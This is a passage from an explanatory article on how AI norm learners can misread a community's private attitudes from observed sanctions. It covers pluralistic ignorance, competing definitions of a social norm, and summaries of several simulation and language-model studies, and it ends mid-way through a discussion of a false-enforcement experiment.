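# When Observed Sanctions Misrepresent Private Norms in AI Norm Learning

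## What does it mean for sanctions to misrepresent a norm?

In AI research, norm learning means getting a system to work out which conduct a community accepts by watching how its members behave. Because communities leave most of their rules unwritten, such a system, called a norm learner, depends heavily on how members react to one another. These reactions are sanctions, acts that show approval or disapproval of someone's conduct, such as praise, a frown, a low rating or expulsion. A learner's sanction record consists of the sanctions it can observe and the occasions on which nobody reacted.

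Learning norms from sanctions works well if people condemn what they think is wrong and let pass what they think is acceptable. People often do this, but they also punish conduct they don't privately object to and keep quiet about conduct they dislike. A learner that assumes sanctions always match private views will then get something wrong about the community. Which mistake it makes depends partly on what a norm is, and philosophers and social scientists still disagree about that.

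### The office case

In an invented office with twenty staff, the working day ends at five, but most people stay until six. Anyone who leaves at five gets a joke about half days, a glance at the clock, or a comment about commitment in their next appraisal. Over a month, twelve of the twenty make such remarks, and nobody defends the people who leave. An outsider whom the staff trust then asks each of them, in confidence, whether it is all right to leave at five. Sixteen say yes and four say no. The outsider also asks how many of the twenty would say no, and the typical guess is fifteen.

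| | In the office | Can a norm learner observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct: what people do | Most stay until six | Yes, given calendars, door logs or the like |
| Sanctions: what people punish or praise | Twelve of twenty criticise colleagues who leave at five | Yes, where the remarks are public or in writing |
| Private attitudes: what each person thinks right | Sixteen of twenty accept leaving at five | Not directly |
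| Second-order beliefs: what each person believes the others think right | The typical guess is that fifteen of twenty object | Not directly |

An AI scheduling assistant with access to the office's messages would find plenty of criticism of people who leave at five and no defence of them. It would probably infer the rule "do not leave on time", and might advise a new employee not to take the 5.10 train. But the criticism is a poor guide to what people in the office think. At most four of the twelve critics can have meant it, so at least eight punished colleagues for something they themselves accept. This is false enforcement, which means punishing others for breaking a rule that the punisher privately rejects. People do it for several reasons, including fear of becoming the next target.

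A "private attitude" is a view about what people ought to do, as distinct from what would be wise. Bicchieri (2017), in *Diagnosing Norms*, gives the example of friends who think that someone ought to diet. They may say so, but they would not punish a refusal, because their concern is the dieter's own health. An employee who tells the outsider "you shouldn't leave at five if you want a promotion" is giving similar advice and may think the rule absurd. Bicchieri complains that survey questions about attitudes are often too vague to separate the two, and a vague survey of this office could easily count such advisers as objectors and find more than four.

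Bicchieri also distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. The guess that fifteen people object is a normative expectation. Across the office, such guesses make up the perceived norm, or what members believe the others approve of. In this case, the perceived norm is far from the private attitudes and much closer to the pattern of criticism.

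### Pluralistic ignorance, preference falsification and self-censorship

The staff are in pluralistic ignorance. Many of them misjudge what the others privately think, and believe their own view is rare when it is common. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, uses the term only when everyone behaves the same way in public and that behaviour contradicts their private views. The wider sense used here does not require uniform behaviour, so it fits an office where a few people go home on time.

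The misjudgment can be large or small. The simulation study *Growing Unpopular Norms* (Merdes, 2017) borrows a distinction between relative and absolute pluralistic ignorance from earlier work on Israeli public opinion. Students are in relative pluralistic ignorance if, for example, they misjudge their classmates' average liking for alcohol by two points on an eleven-point scale. The ignorance is absolute when a group chooses the option that its majority likes least. A yes-or-no choice can turn a relative error into an absolute one, because even a small error can move the perceived view across the dividing line. A learner that sorts all conduct into "allowed" and "forbidden" imposes such a choice.

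Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view one does not hold because of social pressure, and self-censorship means withholding one's real view because of the reaction one expects. In the office as described, both probably occur alongside pluralistic ignorance. The insincere critics falsify their preferences, some of the silent staff censor themselves, and the resulting one-sided criticism keeps everyone wrong about what their colleagues think. But if the case were slightly different, the three might not all occur together.

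Suppose the firm's founder has ordered everyone to criticise anyone who leaves early. The staff do it whenever the founder is in the room, and laugh about it together over lunch. This is preference falsification without pluralistic ignorance, because nobody is fooled. *What are social norms?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a mafia boss wants every front door painted blue. The frightened residents comply and say they approve, but presumably see through one another's claims. Falsification can also occur without self-censorship. A recruit who has no view about closing time might join in the criticism to fit in. She expresses a view she does not hold, but has no view of her own to withhold.

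Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone pretending or keeping quiet out of fear. Suppose nobody in the office has ever mentioned closing time, and most people stay until six to miss the rush hour. Each knows their own reason for staying but takes the others' late hours for dedication, and concludes that the others would think it wrong to leave at five. One psychological explanation, offered in *Diagnosing Norms*, is that people tend to attribute other people's behaviour to conviction and their own to circumstances. *The Rules We Live By* gives a real example of the misjudgment, from Oregon in the early 1970s. All the landlords in a set of interviews said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

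One more change to the example isolates self-censorship. The outsider pins the results of the confidential survey to the noticeboard, so everyone knows that sixteen of the twenty accept leaving at five. The four who object include the head of department, and still nobody contradicts them when they criticise someone for leaving. The sixteen are keeping quiet about their view, without pretending to agree with the four or being mistaken about what the others think.

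These three phenomena affect a norm learner's record differently. Preference falsification adds condemnation that people don't privately believe in. Self-censorship removes objections or defences that people would otherwise have voiced. Pluralistic ignorance is a set of beliefs, so it doesn't change the record by itself, but it gives people a motive to falsify their preferences and to keep quiet.

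Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, argue that pluralistic ignorance must involve misreading a norm. They object to earlier computer models that equated it with the share of individuals whose public position differs from their private one. By that measure, the founder's office would score close to the maximum, although nobody in it is wrong about what anyone else thinks. Lütz and Wardil's work also suggests that the absence of a sanction can mislead people as well as machines. In their main example, no student asks a question after a difficult lecture, and each confused student takes the silence to mean that the others have understood. In their model, every member of a newly formed group begins by doing nothing, and those who would like to act count as starting out in pluralistic ignorance because the inaction around them looks like the norm.

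An unpopular norm is a rule that people publicly follow or enforce although most of them privately reject it. Pluralistic ignorance can produce an unpopular norm, but each can also occur without the other. Merdes points out that witnesses to an emergency may misread one another's hesitation for a few minutes without creating a lasting norm. Merdes also discusses two firms that both pay bribes, though both would prefer that neither did. A firm that stopped alone would lose its contracts, so each would keep paying even if it knew exactly what the other wanted. Whether such bribery counts as a norm is disputed, but staff competing for a single promotion could stay late for the same reason, without misreading one another.

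### Three definitions of a norm

Whether this office has a norm against leaving on time depends on which of three well-developed definitions of a norm we use, even though the table above gives all the relevant facts.

Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* builds norms out of expectations and conditional preferences. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members meet two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of the relevant type.
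- They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. For some people the second belief has to include the possibility of sanctions.

The group also follows the norm if enough of these people believe that the provisos hold. The 2006 definition covers only situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. Merdes finds this restriction too narrow, and the shorter definition in *Diagnosing Norms* leaves it out.

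Nothing in these conditions concerns what members privately think right, and Bicchieri draws the consequence openly. Everyone may follow a norm that most of them dislike. Her example is a community where many women wear a veil without believing that one ought to, because each believes that enough other people think she ought to. The test is whether people would stop conforming if they came to believe that others did not conform or did not expect it of them. In the office, assume that the sixteen would go home at five if they thought their colleagues did the same and saw nothing wrong in it. Then there is a norm against leaving on time, and the staff follow it. The assistant that learned "do not leave on time" has learned a real norm, and goes wrong only if it adds that the staff think leaving at five is wrong. (In the rush-hour version people would stay late whatever the others did or thought.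 The same conduct would then be a shared habit, with no social norm behind it.)

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood take another view in *Explaining Norms* (2013). On their definition, a principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that this is so (quoted in Henderson 2014, *Book Review*). Normative attitudes include judgments about what people ought to do, and reactions such as disapproval.

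By this standard, the assistant may well be wrong about the norm itself, because only four of the twenty think that leaving at five is wrong. The insincere critics don't count, since the definition requires the attitude and they only voice it. The definition also requires knowledge. The staff believe that most of their colleagues object, but they cannot know this because it is false. However, the definition doesn't specify how large "a significant proportion" must be. If four out of twenty is enough, the office may have a norm after all. The staff would then need to know that at least four colleagues object, and it is doubtful whether a mistaken belief in fifteen objectors amounts to that.

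The third definition comes from AI research. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, which they spell out with a thought experiment about memory. In simplified notation, let p(a | o, m) be the probability that a person with memories m responds to the observation o with the action a. Now rewrite the memories, so that wherever someone responded to o with a they responded with a′ instead, and call the result m′. A person is sensitive to convention if

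p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m) and p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′).

In words, the old response becomes less likely than before and less likely than its replacement. In the office example, o is a colleague putting on a coat at five, a is the joke about half days, and a′ is "good night". If staff who remembered only friendly good nights would say "good night" too, then criticizing people who leave at five is a convention, and that convention makes staying late the normative choice.

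Private attitudes play no part in this. Leibo and colleagues note that people often sanction to show that they belong to a group, and that observers learn the same lesson whatever the motive. Insincere criticism therefore supports a norm just as well as sincere criticism, and the assistant is again right about the norm. However, Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for patterns that hold across much of a society, among strangers. They treat the customs of small groups who know each other well as a separate source of appropriateness. The office therefore has a norm in their sense only if its criticism belongs to a wider working culture. Otherwise it has a local convention that settles what is appropriate there, which makes little difference to the assistant.

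The disagreement between these definitions is substantive, and each side has arguments. Brennan and his co-authors imagine the Chastians, who live by a chaste code while many of them secretly would rather follow an unchaste one if enough others did. If conditional preferences made norms, they argue, the secret code would be the Chastians' norm, which seems wrong. The office is similar, since sixteen people would gladly follow a rule that everyone is out by five if the others did. But the paraphrase of Bicchieri that Henderson quotes from the book leaves out her condition that members know the rule exists and applies. Nobody in the office knows of an out-by-five rule, and it is hard to see how a code that each Chastian keeps secret could meet the condition either, so the objection is probably weaker than it first appears.

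Dietrich and Spiekermann raise a better objection. They argue that basing norms on beliefs about other people's attitudes confuses the existence of a norm with a belief that it exists, though they grant that an apparent norm can have consequences as powerful as a real one. In their own theory, communication creates norms, much as signatures create contracts. A norm arises when enough members have conveyed to enough others that they want some conduct to be obligatory, and in the basic version they need not mean it. One of two stricter versions requires the communication to be truthful, and under it the office has no norm, unless four sincere objectors are enough. The other requires only that the audience believe the communication, and under it the office does have a norm. So the question that divides Bicchieri from Brennan and his co-authors recurs within a single theory published in 2026,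 and it seems unlikely to be settled soon.

### What the sanctions misrepresent

We therefore need to specify what the sanctions misrepresent. The claim that the office's sanctions misrepresent its norm is false on Bicchieri's view, false or nearly so on Leibo and colleagues' view, and probably true on Brennan and his co-authors' view. On all three views, the sanctions misrepresent the staff's private attitudes, and we can check this without deciding which theory of norms is right. From here on, "misrepresent" therefore means misrepresenting private attitudes. "Social norm" keeps roughly Bicchieri's sense of a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think that it ought to be followed.

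A sanction record misrepresents private attitudes when an observer who took every sanction as sincere and every silence as acceptance would get the members' views wrong. In the office example, this observer would count twelve of the twenty people as against leaving at five, when only four are. Counting six instead of four would also be a misrepresentation, but it would do no harm if the learner only had to identify the majority view. The serious cases are the two in which the record puts the majority on the wrong side.

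A learner can acquire a prohibition that most members reject. For example, it might take "Do not leave on time" to be the staff's own opinion.

A learner can also miss a prohibition that most members hold. Suppose that senior people in the same office put their names on work by their juniors. Seventeen of the twenty staff think this is wrong, but nobody objects because the people who do it also write the appraisals. The assistant repeatedly sees the practice go unsanctioned, infers that it is acceptable, and may help a manager with the next case. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm requires a pattern of sanctioning, so in their sense there is no norm here for the assistant to miss. For Brennan and his co-authors, whether there is a norm depends on what the staff know about one another's attitudes. If they are aware of one another's disapproval, the office has a norm against taking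 credit and the silence hides it. If each of the seventeen believes that nobody else disapproves, the knowledge condition fails and there is only a widely held private attitude. Henderson recounts a case in which Brennan and his co-authors do see a norm without a matching practice. Most of their imaginary Moldovans think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, but most do it anyway and feel guilty. They also hide it, so an observer at the poolside might see neither the offence nor any punishment.

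A missed prohibition is probably harder to notice than a false one. When an observer infers a false prohibition from people's remarks, someone can go back and ask those people whether they meant them. When an observer misses a prohibition, the only evidence is silence, which may mean that nobody minds, that nobody dares to object, or that there was nothing to react to. As *The Rules We Live By* points out, forbidden conduct seldom occurs where a prohibition is in force, and an observer who doesn't know people's beliefs and expectations cannot tell whether they avoid the conduct because of the prohibition or for some other reason.

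## How do AI systems learn norms from approval and condemnation?

When one driver honks at another, everyone nearby learns something about how people drive there. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) points out that sanctions reward or punish their target and also show bystanders what counts as acceptable. An AI norm learner learns as a bystander, by observing sanctions directed at others.

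Researchers have mostly built norm learners in small simulated worlds, where they can set every participant's preferences and check whether the resulting norm matches anyone's. Some of these learners use past punishment to predict future punishment. Others infer the rules that best explain how participants behave, without using punishment. Neither approach accounts well for people who punish behavior they privately accept.

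### Learning from punishment

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents the Classifier Norm Model, which is designed for groups of simulated agents and learns from punishment. The agents are programs that act in a shared world and learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. They can punish one another by firing a beam at close range.

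The model starts from a record of approvals and disapprovals that every agent can read. Whenever one agent has another within range, it has a "sanctioning opportunity". Firing is recorded as disapproval, and doing anything else is recorded as approval. Each entry includes what the agent could see just before it decided. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a shared database of honks and one-star reviews.

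An agent approves of another simply by not punishing it. By this definition, a driver who isn't honking approves of every car within earshot, even if the driver is timid or listening to the radio. Vinitsky and colleagues mention but don't use the reverse scheme, in which an agent approves by giving a reward and disapproves by withholding one. That scheme also has no way to record "no opinion". In the office where senior people put their names on their juniors' work, the model would miss the prohibition because it is designed to record each silence as approval.

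Each agent then trains a classifier, a neural network that takes in a situation c and outputs a number Ψ(c) between 0 and 1. This is an estimate of the probability that the group would punish. Let z = 1 if an opportunity ended in punishment and z = 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss over the M opportunities in the record:

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

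The loss is largest for confident mistakes. If an agent does punish, the loss is about 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1. With enough data, the best prediction for any kind of situation is the share of opportunities in which agents punished.

An output of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of disapproval. With the formula above, this would amount to majority rule. If ten colleagues are in earshot whenever someone leaves the office at five, and one of them makes the joke about half days, the record gains one disapproval and nine approvals each time. The output settles near 0.1, so the classifier predicts that the group approves.

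In practice, however, Vinitsky and colleagues train on batches of 32 punishments and 1,024 unpunished opportunities, and they average the two groups separately so that each has equal weight. The output then exceeds 0.5 whenever a type of conduct is punished more often than conduct in general. If the staff criticise one another at only one opportunity in a hundred, criticism of one joke in ten is far above average, so the output rises to about 0.92 and the classifier predicts disapproval. The same record can therefore produce either prediction, depending on how the two groups are weighted, which has nothing to do with what the staff think.

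The last component is a motive to punish. On top of the ordinary rewards of the game, an agent receives:

- +α if it punishes and the classifier's output is at least 0.5;
- −β if it punishes and the output is below 0.5;
- nothing if it does not punish.

In the berry game described below, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, so an agent loses twice as much for punishing out of line with the group as it gains for punishing in line with it. Vinitsky and colleagues defend the bonus by assuming that people, too, are intrinsically motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. Neither the classifier nor the bonus depends on an agent's own tastes. Agents get no bonus for obeying, but they learn to obey to avoid being hit by the beam. A first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it from the game for another 25 and deducts 10 points.

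Agents punish what the record suggests the group punishes, and their punishments go into the record. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, because it magnifies weak patterns that arise while the agents are still acting more or less at random. They also had to stop training the classifier after a fixed number of steps. When they let it continue in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's rewards rose early and then fell. They aren't sure why, but one possible explanation they give is that once agents stopped doing what the group punished, the record ran out of examples and the classifier lost the rule it had learned.

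### The blue berries

In the berry game, sixteen agents share a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries can grow. Agents can replant a berry in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. A field of a single colour yields about three times as many berries as an even mixture, so everyone gains if the group agrees on a colour. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent does better if others do the planting. Eight of the agents get two points for a red berry and one for green or blue, while the other eight get two for green and one for red or blue.

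Vinitsky and colleagues ran the game 20 times. In groups with the Classifier Norm Model, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more than those in groups of ordinary learners. They earned more because they changed whom they punished, without punishing more often. Agents who planted nothing or planted a rival colour became more likely to be punished than agents who planted the leading one.

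Some groups settled on planting blue. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who plant nothing, their classifiers learn that the group approves of blue planters, and the bonus then rewards everyone for enforcing the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the blue outcomes as clearly visible among the runs but do not report how many there were.

In a blue field, berries are plentiful and each is worth one point to every agent. But if the whole group switched to red, each berry would be worth twice as much to eight of the agents, and the other eight would lose only the effort of replanting. These groups punish agents for departing from blue, even though blue is nobody's favourite and the group could abandon it almost without loss.

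This looks a lot like an unpopular norm, since the group publicly follows and enforces a rule that goes against its members' preferences. But privately rejecting a rule means having a view about what people ought to do, and the agents have no such views, since their "preference" for red or green is only the number of points they get per berry.

It is also not pluralistic ignorance in the full sense, because no agent is wrong about what another agent thinks. The classifier accurately predicts who will punish what, but no part of the agent estimates what the others would like to plant. Publishing everyone's tastes would probably not change what the group plants, because the others would still punish an agent that planted red alone in a blue field, and its red berries would grow slowly. The agents are like Merdes's two bribe-paying firms and unlike the office staff, most of whom would leave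 at five if they knew one another's views.

The record can also mislead because agents sometimes fire at one another to get to a berry first, and the model counts those shots as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first "norm" their classifiers learn may be as simple as zapping anyone who competes for a visible berry. They see the same ambiguity in honking, which can be a rebuke or a warning, though they think people can usually tell which from context. They also accept that in some games their model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this "a feature not a bug" for simulating human societies, but it would be a serious defect in an assistant that has to advise a new employee.

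### Learning from compliance

If everyone walks around a lawn when the short way leads across it, a visitor can guess that there is a rule against crossing it, even without seeing anyone punished. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that infers rules only this way. Its world has apples, plots of land belonging to different agents, and a river whose pollution slows the apples' growth.

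The learner starts with 68 candidate rules, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. One forbids taking apples from another agent's land. Another obliges cleaners to clean the river once more than 30% of it is dirty. Some make no sense, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Each rule starts with a probability of 0.05, and the learner updates it by Bayes' rule after watching what the others do:

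new probability of rule v ∝ P(observed actions | v) × old probability of v

The learner finds the middle term by working out how an agent that wanted apples would act if v were in force. A rule becomes more probable when others act as it requires and would otherwise have no reason to pass up an apple. The learner adopts a rule once its probability reaches 0.95. If the probability starts at 0.05, reaching that threshold takes evidence that favours the rule by 361 to 1. Nine observations would be enough if each were twice as likely with the rule as without it.

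The calculation assumes that the other agents intend to comply with a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, and that they know for certain what those norms are. Oldenburg and Tan concede that the second assumption may be false, because the others may be just as unsure as the learner. They keep it so that the learner doesn't have to infer what everyone else believes about the norms. But pluralistic ignorance consists of such beliefs, so this simplification leaves it out of the model.

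In Oldenburg and Tan's main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 time steps, with 13 runs per condition. When the experienced agents followed five rules, the learner's recall was 0.83, meaning that it found 83% of them. Its precision was only 0.32, so about two thirds of the rules it adopted were not among the five. This works out to roughly thirteen adopted rules, four of them real. A quarter of the way through, recall had been 0.25 and precision 0.47, so with more watching the learner found more of the real rules, but a smaller share of the rules it adopted were real.

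The low precision is partly an artefact, because a group that cleans the river at 30% dirt also cleans it at 40%, and the learner often adopted both versions of the rule. Other errors were real. The experienced agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving was forbidden then. Oldenburg and Tan call such rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also missed some real rules. One required farmers to pay their cleaner, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the learner's average confidence in that rule was only 0.4, apparently because it took the failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

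So the learner picked up false prohibitions and missed a real obligation even though every experienced agent was sincere. An observer who finds either mistake in a real community therefore shouldn't assume that people there are hiding their views.

Another experiment began with no norms. Three learners each drew a set of rules at random according to their current beliefs, followed it for 15 steps, and drew again. If one of them stood still because it was trying out a rule, the others assumed it knew the rules and became more likely to stand still too. Without any punishment, the groups converged on shared rules that none of their members had held at the start. One of the most common rules was useful and required agents in one of the roles to clean a dirty river. But a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty was just as common, and seems to have emerged in eight of the 13 runs.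 A ban on moving while facing east seems to have emerged in six.

This comes closer to pluralistic ignorance than the blue berries do. At first every learner is wrong about the others, mistaking their experiments for knowledge, much like the confused students in Lütz and Wardil's lecture hall. But the mistake disappears as the group converges, because everyone comes to believe in the rule and follow it. The rule is then really shared, and no one rejects it in private. Oldenburg and Tan gave their agents a fixed penalty for breaking any rule they believed in, and they think this probably helped keep the useless rules in place.

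### What each learner assumes

Neither of these learners allows for someone who enforces a rule without caring about the result. People do seem to allow for this. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 Americans about short stories. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has seen it, either objects or says nothing. Participants thought a tray-return norm was less likely after Bailey left the tray, but their estimate rose if Casey objected. If Casey said nothing, their estimate stayed lower. So people also treat silence as evidence against a norm, though they don't simply treat it as approval.

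Tan and Ong compared these answers with Bayesian models in which the norm and each person's own desires can both influence that person's actions. The models' conclusions correlated with the participants' at between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on the story and the model. A model that left out desires correlated at only 0.38 for the tray story and 0.46 for a second story, about littering. Participants also judged Casey more likely to object if the norm existed, whether or not Casey wanted the tray returned. This suggests they could imagine someone enforcing a norm for reasons other than personal concern. That falls short of false enforcement, because a person may not care about a tray and still think that people ought to return it.

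| | Evidence | Assumed link between conduct and attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Punishments, and chances to punish that nobody took | To punish is to disapprove, and not to punish is to approve |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Compliance and violation | Everyone knows the same rules and intends to follow them |
| Tan and Ong | Compliance, violation, objections and silence | Conduct reflects both the norm and the person's own desires |

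None of the three models has a variable for what a critic believes the other members think, so even with unlimited data they could not represent the office staff's guesses about one another. Oldenburg and Tan's learner would not register the criticism, but it would probably infer a rule from people staying until six when they could be at home.

They can still be good models of norms. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as a pattern of sanctioning, which is what the Classifier Norm Model learns. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden norm, similarly defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. The newcomer may use both compliance, which narrows down the candidate rules, and sanctions, which show directly what the community treats as forbidden. Problems arise when a developer treats such a learner's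 output as a report of what people think is right.

### Silly rules

Research on "silly rules" suggests that the useless rules in these experiments are not simply errors, and that a better learner would not discard every rule that does no good. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and silly if it does not. A speed limit is important in this sense, and a dress code is silly, though it may mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

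Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their main example from ethnographic work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making arrows, use only dark feathers, keep the arrows warm in smoke and carry far more than they need. On nine hunting trips they took 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned only what helps an arrow fly would drop most of these practices, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would then be breaking rules. Their best evidence is that the others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. This sanction is evidence of a norm that a study of usefulness would miss.

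Why would a group keep such rules? In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, people benefit from belonging to a group only if more than half of the bystanders are willing to punish those who break important rules. Members can't see this willingness directly, but each time a rule of any kind comes up they learn whether one more bystander would punish. Silly rules provide extra occasions to find out. The simulations used 100 agents per group and 1,000 groups per setting, and they tested what happened when members suddenly became unsure how many punishers there were:

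- If 60% were in fact punishers and punishing was cheap, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members.
- If only 40% were punishers, so that staying was a losing bet, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.
- If members had been confident about the share of punishers all along, silly rules were only an expense, and groups with many of them were likelier to shrink or collapse.

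*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports a second benefit, in learning how to punish. The agents ate berries of 24 colours, one of them poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, so they struggled to work out what had harmed them. A taboo on the poisonous berry helped. When a harmless berry was also taboo, the agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and the group did better in the middle stages of training. Punishing takes the same skills whichever berry is taboo, so the second taboo gave the agents more practice.

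A rule's uselessness is therefore poor evidence that people reject it. A learner that discarded every silly rule it inferred would give bad advice to anyone joining a real community. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of treating every enforced rule as equally important to people. A system that does this will relax all the rules equally when it can't keep them all, although it should give up the dress code before the speed limit.

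These studies provide less evidence about sincerity. The punishers in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' study are designed to always punish and have no opinions about the rules. In Köster and colleagues' game, the environment sets which berries are taboo and rewards agents for hitting offenders. Silly rules help group members learn whether others will enforce the rules, but insincere punishers may do so as dependably as sincere ones. Frequent enforcement of trivial rules therefore gives a norm learner more sanctions to learn from, but doesn't make them a better guide to private attitudes.

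### How deployed models learn norms

The learners described so far are research prototypes. The large language models behind today's chatbots and assistants learn norms mainly from text, human ratings and written principles, and sanctions are only part of what they learn from.

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text. This text contains many sanctions, including complaints, bad reviews and public shaming. It also contains advice and codes of conduct, as well as anonymous confessions and survey results, in which people say what they think when nobody they know is listening. A language model could therefore learn both that office workers mock colleagues who leave on time and that many of the mockers don't mean it, which the Classifier Norm Model could not. Tests would be needed to show whether models actually distinguish the two. Text can also be out of date.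 *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a technique that trains agents on children's stories as examples of good behaviour, and warns that stories even ten or twenty years old may teach norms that people have since dropped.

Developers then train the model on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training rewards the model for answers that this network scores highly. This closely resembles the Classifier Norm Model, which also trains a predictor of approval and rewards agreement with it, and a low rating is also a sanction. However, developers ask raters for a verdict on each comparison, so silence isn't counted as approval. Raters also don't usually judge in front of the community whose norms the model is meant to learn, which removes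 some of the pressure to conform, though their ratings may have other faults.

Written principles don't depend on observed sanctions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of a charter. The paper's most recent example, Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, contrasts clear rules, which are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", with judgment, which can adapt to new ones. The paper argues that an approach favouring judgment should in principle cope better when norms change. But a model judging what is acceptable in an office presumably gets much of its idea of offices from text.

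Some researchers object to fixing norms in advance by any of these methods. The anonymous conference submission *Altared Environments* argues that developers lack the legitimacy to choose a society's norms, and that norms emerge and change through a social process, so a system should learn to read a community's institutions. Its experiment puts an "altar" in the middle of a berry field, showing the colour the community wants planted. Half of the sixteen agents preferred red and half green, and the altar showed red. Agents that could consult the altar earned more reward than agents that had to discover the same rule from the rewards and penalties for punishing, although both groups got more than 95% of the field planted in one colour. But the environment rewarded agents only for punishments that matched the altar, so the experiment can't show what happens when a community's official rule conflicts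 with its everyday sanctions.

A language model can also try to infer norms from the people around it while it is in use. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Simulated users followed a hidden policy, such as being selfish, and an assistant revised its own policy after each round to match their behavior. The assistant matched the users' offers after a single revision. When 80% of the users were selfish and the rest altruistic, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish assistant. The assistant learned more slowly when users made generous offers in rude language, a small version of the problem of tone and conduct conflicting. In every version of the experiment, though, the offers followed the users' real policy, so the assistant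 could safely copy them.

Learning from sanctions alone is harder. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents with a memory of past exchanges mostly failed to learn a community's arbitrary rules when the only punishment was a refusal to share answers. It also found that agents with an added component for inferring norms tended to copy other members' quirks along with the rules. This suggests that an assistant joining the office today would probably rely more on what it already knows about offices than on what it sees there. However, the refusals in the study didn't indicate what the newcomer had done wrong, and a joke about half days, made as someone puts on a coat at five, is much easier to interpret.

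## Why do people punish, or fail to punish, against their own opinion?

A joke about half days is a useful clue only if the person making it means it. In the office, at least eight of the twelve critics don't. Fear of criticism explains why they stay until six, but not why they criticise others. They could obey the rule by staying until six and saying nothing, and every joke makes a rule they dislike harder to escape.

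Some groups require members to criticise rule-breakers as well as obey the rules. Under some student honour codes, a student who fails to report a cheat is as guilty as the cheat. The office has no such code, so its critics must have another motive.

### Criticism as proof of sincerity

A person who follows a rule only to fit in may worry that others will notice. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) argues that this worry drives false enforcement. True believers distrust people who merely comply, since such people may stop when nobody is watching. Liars also tend to overestimate how easily others see through them. Criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way for an insincere follower to pass as a believer. If this is right, false enforcement should come from people who have already complied, and only when others can see them enforce the rule.

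To test this, Willer and colleagues invited 52 students at a private university to taste three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the experimenters had added vinegar to cup C. Each student sat at a computer and believed that five other tasters were entering grades, but the computer generated those grades. The four tasters who went before the student gave A high grades and on average graded B below even the vinegary C, although A and B were identical. The student went fifth, and then a sixth taster disagreed with the first four by giving B the same top grade as A. To make the students care about their reputations, the experimenters told them that the group would meet face to face afterwards.

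Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 graded B below A. Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability, half of them anonymously. The other half expected the group to see their grades and had to go first, so they had nobody to copy. Students who had sided with the majority graded the dissenter below the majority in public, but above it in private. The other students did not favour the majority in either condition.

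Some of the 27 students must have been sincere. Eleven students graded B above A with nobody urging them to, so a similar number may have liked A better. But sincere differences in taste don't explain the result, because an honest taster would have no reason to think less of the dissenter once the grades were public. However, each condition included only about thirteen or fourteen of these students.

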